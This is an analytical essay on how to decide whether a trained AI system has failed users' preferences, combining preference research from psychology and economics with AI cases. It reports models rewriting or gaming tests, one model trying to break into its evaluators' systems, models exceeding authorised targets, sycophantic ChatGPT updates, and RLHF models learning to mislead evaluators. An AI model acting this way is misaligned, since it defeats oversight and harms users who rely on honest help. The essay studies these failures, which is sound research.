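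Users may have conflicting reactions to an answer's length even when they overlook nothing. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The developers evidently thought this had gone too far. In a milder case, a user choosing between two answers to a medical question might prefer the longer one with more warnings, then read only the first few lines and wish it were shorter. Neither reaction is obviously mistaken, since the warnings could have mattered. The criterion doesn't settle which reaction is right, so a developer who suspects that users choose longer answers without being better served by them can't use it to establish a failure. Under the weak version, the developer could still look for better evidence, such as whether users read the extra text or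 act on it.

People also come to welcome some unexpected solutions. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that broke an old convention about where to place such a stone. David Silver of DeepMind recalls, in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won, and Silver says players now accept the idea as part of the game. The move was not reward hacking, because AlphaGo was scored on winning and its designers wanted it to win. But a rule based on experts' first reactions could have classed it as a failure. Under the convergence criterion, an investigator could not call the move a failure, because players later approved of it, and would clear it after discarding the first reactions for misjudging the consequences.

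### Whether an instruction is a preference

One could reply that a coding agent's job is to follow instructions, so we don't need to know what anybody prefers. Evaluators' definitions suggest this. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. METR's definition includes strategies that the task disallows. On this view the criterion can't excuse a breach of the rules, because it was never meant to apply to breaches.

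The reply is convincing where the rules are explicit. In one AISI test, a setup error had made a hacking exercise impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Calling that a breach doesn't require a survey of preferences. The model's opinion of its conduct doesn't matter either. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. These answers are not evidence of what any person wanted, so they can't create the disagreement that would block a finding under the criterion.

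But instructions can conflict. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench tells the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, without changing them. When the tests contradict the description, it can't do both. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of these tasks, compared with 1% and 33% under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was wrong. Passing under the strict prompt is disobedience, but an agent that passes under the loose one has obeyed half of a contradictory request. To call that a failure, we have to decide which half the user cared about more. It was probably the description, since tests are meant to check that code does what it should, but we reach that conclusion by thinking about what the user wants.

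An agent can also disobey an instruction without doing anything the user would regret. In another case, a test had been altered to assert something false about how a piece of software behaves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected the assertion, although its instructions said in capital letters not to modify the tests. A user who gave that order might be pleased to find the test corrected, but an expert might reply that tests are useless as a check if the agent can rewrite them whenever it thinks they are wrong. The criterion does not settle whether the user got what they wanted, but the model certainly disobeyed, so anyone who calls this case a failure should say which of the two they mean.

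The reply is weakest where the instruction is only implied. Belenky and colleagues describe reward hacking by deployed agents as a gap between stated and intended requirements, where the easiest plan that satisfies the request is one the user would not have accepted. Applying that definition requires knowing what the user would have accepted, which is a fact about preferences unless the agent's role comes with a norm that everyone recognises, as it does in a job interview.

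The newest results suggest that this type of case may become more important. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Astra's overall score on CheatBench was 47%, which fell to 4% when Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling it to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. Much of Astra's remaining cheating therefore seems to occur where nobody has stated the rule. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, as the same sentence raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 75% to 80%.

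A company that counted every breach of an explicit rule as a failure, and used the criterion only where no rule settled the matter, would excuse very few of the recorded coding and agent hacks. If it relied on the criterion alone, a breach would count as a failure only when the elicitation methods agreed about preferences, and a case such as the rewritten test would not be recorded as a failure.

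### The cases sorted

Clear cases greatly outnumber contested ones in the record, partly because of how researchers find them. Zhong and colleagues built tasks in which any success had to be a hack, and Luo and colleagues presumed each success legitimate until they found evidence against it. The choice of tasks also affects what researchers find. Luo and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that o3 hacked in 30.4% of attempts on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring function in the first. So we can't use the share of clear cases in the literature to estimate their share among all failures. Contested failures are harder to recognise and less likely to be written up, and they may be more common in conversation, where users rarely set a task with a right answer.

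The verdicts in the table below assume that investigators have discarded approval from people who didn't know how the system got its result. The last row, which covers the conversations in which Claude encouraged false beliefs, is the only one where the criterion might excuse a system that has seriously harmed someone.

| Case | Verdict | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Error code that equals any text | Condemned | The instructions asked for honest code; later agreement is inferred |
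| Hidden answer extracted during a METR test | Condemned | METR counts it as failure; wider agreement is inferred |
| Known fix copied during a benchmark | Condemned for the evaluator | The audit counts it as a violation; agreement across methods is inferred |
| Rival candidate's story read in a writing interview | Condemned | Inferred from the ordinary rules of an interview |
| Outdated setting kept for "compatibility" | Condemned after close reading | An AI monitor approved; the researchers did not |
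| Chess engine used under the original prompt | No verdict | The prompt leaves the rules unclear |
| Tests placed in the wrong file | No verdict | Inferred; developers may not care |
| False test corrected against orders | No verdict on preference | The breach of instructions is certain |
| Longer answer with more warnings | No verdict | Hypothetical user with mixed reactions |
| Known fix copied for a developer who wants the bug gone | Cleared | Inferred from the purpose of the request |
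| AlphaGo's unconventional move | Cleared | Players' own change of mind, as Silver recalls it |
| False beliefs encouraged in conversation | Cleared if users approve however asked | Ratings and transcripts; no study compared methods |

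## What disagreement between methods shows

Elicitation methods disagree about the chess engine, the misplaced tests and the longer answer with more warnings, so the convergence criterion doesn't settle these cases. Such disagreement would support the strong version, that there was no preference to miss, only if people who have a preference rarely gave conflicting answers about it. Psychologists had the same difficulty when they tried to measure traits such as honesty and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly.

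### Convergent and discriminant validity

A questionnaire is reliable if people who take it twice get similar scores, but it could be measuring the wrong thing both times. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske therefore look for agreement between methods that differ as much as possible, such as a questionnaire and ratings by colleagues. They call this agreement convergent validity, and the convergence criterion applies the same idea to preferences.

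They also require discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should not agree too closely. To check for both, they measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. The classmates had probably formed a general opinion of each child, which affected every rating they gave. Anyone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are usually honest.

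Another example is a test of social intelligence from the same period. Three of its parts covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of other people's moods. Their correlations with one another were only 0.23 to 0.31, lower than their correlations with a test of general mental alertness (0.29 to 0.48). This gave psychologists little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

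In both cases, measures that should have agreed did so poorly, and only the other correlations suggested why. Campbell and Fiske call this situation common and end by warning that it has several possible explanations. Neither method may measure the trait, only one may, or the trait may not be a single thing, so that each test draws out its own kind of response. The weak version of the criterion fits the explanations in which the methods are at fault, while the strong version requires the trait itself, here the preference, to be missing. All these explanations predict low agreement, so low agreement doesn't show which is correct.

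An investigator could use the same approach on a chatbot. Suppose users' thumbs-ups conflict with how useful they judge the replies to be a week later. If the investigator also asks how friendly each reply was and finds that the thumbs-ups follow friendliness more closely than usefulness, the thumbs-up is probably a poor measure of usefulness, and the users may have had a definite preference. But if the thumbs-ups follow nothing else and change when users rate the same reply again, many users may have had no opinion to report, like the people with non-attitudes whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe. This isn't conclusive, because an investigator can check only the alternatives they think of.

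Campbell and Fiske require less agreement than the convergence criterion does. Given the state of psychology at the time, they wanted "some convergence, not complete congruence", and they accepted two clearly distinct methods as a minimum. By their standard, agreement among the other methods still counts when one method disagrees.

### How much a split should count

Suppose an investigator has three elicitation methods and thinks there is a 70% chance that a user has a real preference between replies *x* and *y*. If the user has a preference, each method identifies it 75% of the time, and the methods make errors independently. If the user has no preference, each method gives a random answer.

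When there is a preference, all three methods are right with probability 0.75³ ≈ 0.42 and all three are wrong with probability 0.25³ ≈ 0.02. They therefore agree about 44% of the time and split about 56% of the time. When there is no preference, they agree 25% of the time by chance and split the other 75%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a preference exists after a split is

(0.7 × 0.5625) / (0.7 × 0.5625 + 0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.64.

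The investigator was 70% confident that this user has a preference and should now be 64% confident. The drop is small because the methods often disagree even for people who do have preferences. Agreement among all the methods would be somewhat more informative, raising the probability to about 80%.

Better methods make a split much more telling, as the same calculation shows for other levels of accuracy:

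| Accuracy of each method | Chance that all three agree if a preference exists | Probability of a preference after a split | Probability of a preference after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

A defender of the strong version who wants to argue from disagreement must therefore first show that the methods are accurate, at around 90% or better in this example. The usual evidence of accuracy is that the methods agree, which the defender can't cite when they disagree. The defender can instead test the methods on questions whose answers we already know.

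So far the calculation treats all splits alike, as the criterion does, but the direction of a split also matters. Suppose the user initially had a 35% chance of preferring *y* and the same chance of preferring *x*. If two methods then put *y* first and one puts *x* first, the chance of a preference for *y* rises to 48%, the chance of a preference for *x* falls to 16%, and the chance of no preference is 36%. The investigator now has more reason to think that a proxy favouring *x* missed a real preference, yet the criterion leaves the case undecided.

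With more methods, the criterion discards even more information. If seven of nine such methods favoured the same reply, the probability that a preference exists would rise to 0.83, which is higher than if three methods all agreed. A five-to-four split would lower it to 0.42. The criterion treats both results the same because both are splits.

These figures assume that the methods' errors are independent, and agreement is weaker evidence when methods share an error. They also assume that people with no preference answer at random, but there is good experimental evidence that they often don't.

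### Discovered preferences and coherent arbitrariness

The economist Charles Plott defended the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but may need practice to act on them. On this view, biases affect people's answers to unfamiliar questions, but with enough experience and something at stake, they settle on choices that reflect those preferences. If Plott is right, the weak version is correct about most early disagreements, and an investigator could resolve many of them by waiting.

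Some experiments support him. In *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) had people choose repeatedly between gambles that usually lead to inconsistent choices. The inconsistencies became less common when people saw the outcome of each choice, but not when they repeated the task without seeing the outcomes.

Market experiments have had mixed results. *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2009) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices seen in the mug experiment shrank as people traded repeatedly, but preference reversals did not decay in the same way. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Sugden recalls running other tests of Plott's hypothesis in which violations of the standard theory often persisted despite repeated experience and real incentives.

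Even when answers settle down, discovery may not be the reason. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden describe shaping, in which people adjust their preferences in response to the prices they see. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) looked for this tendency in repeated auctions and found that market experience eliminated some anomalies and created new ones. A chatbot user whose ratings become steadier over several months may likewise have found out what is useful, or may just have got used to what the chatbot provides.

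Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, show that people's valuations can be orderly even when they start from an irrelevant number. They showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so they largely agreed on which product was worth more while having little idea what either was worth to them.

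To rule out the possibility that the students were just unsure how good the products were, Ariely and colleagues used a loud, unpleasant noise that people could sample in full. They asked some participants whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All participants then named the payments they would really require for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40 cents. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in much the same proportions, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice.

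Auctions didn't bring the valuations together either. When people in small groups bid against one another for the chance to be paid for listening to a noise, bids converged within each group, but towards that group's own arbitrary level. The average payment was 59 cents in groups that had started with a high number and 8 cents in groups that had started with a low one. This is a problem for Plott, because a researcher who watched only one group would have seen its members' valuations converge with experience.

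In a further experiment, participants heard three different noises and considered a new price before naming their own for each. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. For the third noise, the group that began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that began with 90 cents asked for 63, although each group had just seen the other's starting number. If people had treated the numbers as information about the noises, the order should have made no difference.

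Ariely and colleagues conclude that people often start with only a range of acceptable prices. Something irrelevant fixes their first answer within that range, and they keep later answers consistent with it. Someone who remembered every earlier choice and avoided contradicting it would look perfectly rational, even if their first choice reflected no preference.

In the worked example, suppose that people with no preference repeat their first answer under all three methods 80% of the time and answer at random otherwise. They would then be unanimous 85% of the time, almost twice as often as people with a real preference. Unanimity would lower the probability that a preference exists from 0.70 to 0.55, and a split would raise it to 0.90. The 80% figure is invented, and people with real preferences may repeat themselves too, but the example shows that we can't interpret agreement or disagreement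 without knowing how people answer when they have nothing to report. An investigator can reduce this repetition by leaving time between questions or by randomly assigning different people to different methods.

In another respect, these experiments support the criterion. In a version with larger payments, Ariely and colleagues took the starting number from each person's social security number. People with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and people with low numbers asked for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off, their starting number had no detectable effect. The criterion uses people's choices between two replies, which are closer to rankings than to prices. If a user's comparisons are steady while their scores out of 100 vary, the most likely explanation is that the scores are a poor measure.

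Comparisons are not always reliable, however. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports cases in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999) says most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to something. If those preferences become stable with experience, the strong version could be true of a user's first week with an assistant but not of the same user a year later.

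### Asking people which answer is theirs

In a 2015 email exchange that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested a more direct way to tell the two versions apart. When people's answers conflict, we can show them the conflict and ask which answer better represents them.

Kahneman's example used two questions. In the first, you have lost a theatre ticket and must decide whether to buy another. In the second, you have lost the price of a ticket in cash before buying one. Many people would buy in the second case but not in the first. Kahneman noticed that people who answered the ticket question first often switched to buying when they reached the cash question, while those who answered the cash question first went on to buy in both cases. He took this to mean that people regard the cash question, which is broader, as a better guide to what they want. We would expect this result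 under the weak version, since there was a preference and one question revealed it better.

Kahneman had seen a different reaction to a choice between public health programmes, where people's answers depend on whether the question describes the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. People who saw that they had contradicted themselves were "dumbfounded" and did not feel that either answer was the true one. He concluded that in such cases "Preference is gone", which is the strong version's claim.

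By his own account these were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people's views about their true selves are any steadier than their choices. Bernheim and Rangel's objection, that this only yields another choice, applies too. Still, the reaction provides evidence that the disagreement alone does not. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews also produced both results. Most of the students eventually revised an answer, but a few held out. An AI developer could do the same by showing users the reply they had praised and their later complaint about it. If most of them promptly said that the complaint was right, it would be hard to argue that they'd had no preference.

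### When the checks disagree

Investigators can also try to resolve a disagreement between methods by discarding mistaken answers, as Bernheim and Rangel proposed. That works only if they can recognise a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of recognising mistakes, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's goals and perfect skill at pursuing them would choose differently.

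In a typical task, participants chose between $16 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 less in the rest. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would therefore take the certain amount half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time. Other tasks offered the same prizes with every probability divided by five, such as a 20% chance of $16 or a 10% chance of $30. Under standard theory, this should not change anyone's choice, but participants picked the safer option about 15 percentage points less often. Economists call this the common ratio effect, in which two ways of asking about the same trade-off get different answers.

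Whether this behaviour is a mistake depended on the method of checking:

- **Understanding.** Participants filled in a table of the chances and prizes for each option. Those who filled it in correctly chose the certain amount 75% of the time, against 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding did not explain their caution.
- **Confidence.** Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When it was below 50, they chose the safer option 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. By this test, the suspect choices were the bold ones.
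- **Pattern matching.** Participants also faced tasks that looked like the gambles but involved only arithmetic, so one option was objectively better. They got 24% of these wrong, and their errors resembled their behaviour in the gambles. By this test, the caution itself was probably an error.

Bernheim and colleagues investigated the methods and found that two of them were largely measuring something other than mistakes. Someone who knew only the methods' verdicts might have inferred that there is no fact about which choices were mistakes.

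The researchers asked 600 new participants why they had felt less than fully confident. Only 22% of the gambles examined had a top-rated reason implying that the participant might have chosen badly. In half of the gambles, a top-rated reason was simply that the chosen option was risky. A person can be certain that a gamble is worth taking and still be unsure that it will pay off, and the confidence rating did not separate doubt about the choice from doubt about the outcome.

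Pattern matching failed because some participants mistook the arithmetic tasks for gambles. These participants chose the apparently safe option 71% of the time in the tasks where one option required no calculation, while the rest chose it 53% of the time, close to the correct 50%. Reminders that there was no risk weakened the pattern. Misunderstanding the arithmetic tasks doesn't mean these participants were mistaken about the real gambles.

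The check on understanding was more trustworthy, but it missed about a quarter of the errors in the arithmetic tasks, which should have been easy to check. It therefore isn't enough to show that the cautious choices were sound.

The experiments compared ways of detecting mistakes, not ways of asking people what they want, so they bear on the convergence criterion only by analogy. But they are a clear case of methods disagreeing because some were poor, and the poor ones could be identified without relying on agreement because the arithmetic tasks had known answers. A developer could likewise test each rating method on pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply contains a plain error or merely repeats the question. A method that often missed such faults would deserve little weight when it disagreed with the others on a harder case.

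But passing such a test would not be enough. In the arithmetic tasks, confidence was a good guide to who had chosen correctly, and participants often blamed low confidence on shortcuts or poor understanding. In the gambles, answers to the same confidence question mostly reflected risk. Similarly, a thumbs-up could be a good guide to the quality of answers about spelling but a poor guide to the quality of advice about a quarrel.

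### Leaving social media

Studies of social media seem to show this kind of conflict on a large scale. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate. That group had about an hour more free time a day and reported slightly higher well-being than the others, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

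*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger study, found smaller effects in the same direction. Participants deactivated one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. An index of their happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who deactivated for one week.

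Suppose a platform uses time spent on it as a proxy for what its users want. The payments people demand to leave suggest that they want to stay, but their mood afterwards suggests they'd be better off leaving. If an investigator counted both as elicitation methods, the criterion wouldn't settle whether this is reward hacking.

But mood and price may measure different things. People also use Facebook to follow the news and keep in touch, and the 2020 study found that those who left knew less about current events. A user could reasonably accept a slightly lower mood for these benefits. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, measures of different things should differ, so the disagreement is no evidence that users lack a preference, and it doesn't show that either measure is faulty.

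The 2020 study contains a more genuine conflict, because people answered the same kind of question about the same kind of choice differently before and after four weeks without Facebook. Afterward, they asked for up to 14% less money to give it up again, and they kept using it less once the experiment ended. Plott could say that they had discovered how little they missed it. The break may also have weakened a habit and so changed what they wanted, in which case both answers were accurate when people gave them. Either way, most of the original valuation remained, so it was not simply a mistake that experience corrected.

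Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found what looks like the sharpest contradiction in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked college students about going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. If everyone else stayed, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Yet they would pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

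These answers concern different alternatives. A student who leaves alone misses whatever friends are sharing, but has much less to miss if everyone else leaves too. One consistent ranking covers both answers, with everyone off the platform at the top, everyone on it in the middle, and being the only one to leave at the bottom. An investigator who reduced both questions to "Do users want TikTok?" would find that the answers conflict. On the strong version of the requirement, the investigator would then conclude that the students had no preference that the platform could fail to satisfy, even though they may have had a definite one.

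A fair test therefore has to compare the same two outcomes under each method, including the alternative that matters. Time on the platform shows only whether someone stays or leaves while others stay. No user alone can make everyone leave, so an investigator has to ask people whether they would prefer that.

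## When every method agrees and people are still harmed

Disagreement between elicitation methods turned out to be weak evidence that someone has no preference. Agreement could still be strong evidence that a proxy has served people well, but critics of the convergence criterion deny this too. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems to support them, although the signals agreed less than their argument requires.

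### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

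Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, disliked the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

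OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and now says that decision was wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers' unease means the signals did not fully agree. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, an investigator who counted the testers' opinions would have found disagreement and withheld a verdict. An investigator who counted only ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits would have cleared the update, and neither investigator could have used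 the criterion to call it a failure.

The version that OpenAI restored may be closer to what the critics have in mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the restored version, which again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm could be if many users were content with a model that was bad for them, though they don't show that the model caused each crisis or that these users would have approved of it under every method.

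### Flattery in controlled experiments

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provide better evidence about cause and effect. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

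Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of sycophantic replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies felt 25% to 62% more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts.

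Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the experiments that compared these measures, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company tracking all three measures would have seen them agree.

But the same people gave all three ratings at about the same time, after seeing only one kind of reply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose which one to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Ratings and side-by-side choices therefore both favour flattery for many people, though the two studies had different participants and nearly half of those given a choice picked another chatbot.

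The experiments also had no neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral conversations and found that flattery did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone differs from being unwilling to apologise, so the two studies are compatible, but the second is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to flattery.

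### Whose harm it is

If someone deserves an apology and never gets it, the most obvious harm is to them. The user may also suffer, by losing a friend or learning nothing from the quarrel, but Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions and did not follow their relationships afterwards. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. For them, feeling surer that they were right could have been an improvement.

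Measuring a user's preferences more accurately won't reveal harm to somebody else. A user who has quarreled with a friend, wants to hear that they were right, and is told so has got what they wanted. The friend would presumably prefer a critical reply, but the proxy stands in only for what users want. An investigator could apply the criterion to everyone a reply affects. If the friend then gave the same answer under every method, that might show that the reply had failed the friend, but not that it had failed the user.

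In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments established a causal link and that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences. But Meng disputes the comparison with people, arguing that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real social situations, where they also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that reducing sycophancy could make AI systems seem less empathetic and harder to use.

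The first point affects the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but not the experiments, because they randomly assigned participants to one kind of reply or the other, and a flattering friend might do just as much damage. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether close friends would have agreed with the chatbot more or less often.

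### Why agreement can mislead

Elicitation methods can agree and all be wrong if they share a source of error, just as ten people reading the same out-of-date timetable will agree on the wrong departure time. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in both the training reward and the A/B tests for its update, so a tendency to approve of flattery would have inflated both. Side-by-side choices and daily visits are different methods, but the same pleasure in being praised could also have raised the update's results on those.

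*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how this error spreads through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on people's judgments. The paper distinguishes what developers want, such as a correct program, from the approval of human evaluators and from the automatic reward used in training. Hurried evaluators take shortcuts and the automatic reward imitates their judgments, so a model that learns to exploit the reward may also fool the evaluators.

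In a pilot study for their programming task, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. That reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so checking the reward against human judgment would have made it look like a better measure than correctness itself.

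After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of a reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, that share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

Later work has weakened these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When they fixed these problems in one setting and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, so the original result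 depended on more than the shortened stories.

They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The original experiment still shows that a model can learn to fool people along with its reward model, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in competent training.

In the worked example with three elicitation methods, if the user definitely has a preference and the methods are 75% accurate with independent errors, as before, about 4% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Shared errors would raise that figure.

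Now suppose that a shared bias makes all three methods wrong 20% of the time, and that they work as before the rest of the time. They are all right in 0.8 × 0.75³ ≈ 34% of cases and all wrong in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 21%. The proportion of unanimous verdicts that are wrong is

0.2125 / (0.3375 + 0.2125) ≈ 0.39.

The bias has also reduced each method's accuracy to 60%, but that doesn't explain the whole increase in wrong unanimous verdicts. If we improve the methods until each is right 75% of the time despite the bias, 23% of unanimous verdicts are still wrong. The methods would then agree in 86% of cases, about twice as often as independent methods would, and an investigator could easily mistake that agreement for a sign of quality.

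Adding more methods with the same bias makes matters worse:

| Number of methods | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, independent errors | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 82% |

With ten methods, at least one usually makes an ordinary mistake and breaks the agreement, so the bias is the main thing that can still make all ten agree. The 20% figure is invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent for chatbot ratings. But the example shows that we can't judge what unanimity is worth by counting methods.

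### Adding later, informed and outside judgments

A defender of the criterion can reply that the problem in these cases is the choice of methods, not the rule. If flattery inflates all the quick ratings, investigators should also ask people later, give them more information, or consult someone who isn't involved.

Suppose a fourth method joins the three biased ones, and it is also right 75% of the time but doesn't share their bias. The proportion of unanimous verdicts that are wrong falls from 39% to 17%. When the new method contradicts the other three, it is right 65% of the time, compared with 10% if all four made independent errors. OpenAI's expert testers may have been in a similar position to the fourth method, and a simple vote would have been the wrong way to weigh their judgment.

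Under this criterion, however, the fourth method's disagreement only moves the case from "no failure" to "no verdict". To conclude that there was a failure, the investigator must discard the other three methods as mistaken, which Bernheim and Rangel sometimes allow.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help for products that had to meet a requirement, such as an 8K screen. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. The researchers had trained one version on immediate feedback and another on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Right after shopping, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first version's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

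An investigator has good reason to discard the first ratings here, because people gave them before they knew whether they had bought the right thing. But that was easy to check in this case, because the researchers had assigned the requirement that the screen have 8K resolution. The outcome of advice about a quarrel is seldom so clear.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal advice over a longer period. For three weeks, people discussed topics such as relationships and habits with an assigned chatbot, while a control group had none. Asking the same questions again did not expose a problem. In session after session, people with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people with the neutral one, and their sense that it understood them grew. But when the researchers asked about satisfaction with real-world social interactions, people with the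 sycophantic chatbot averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

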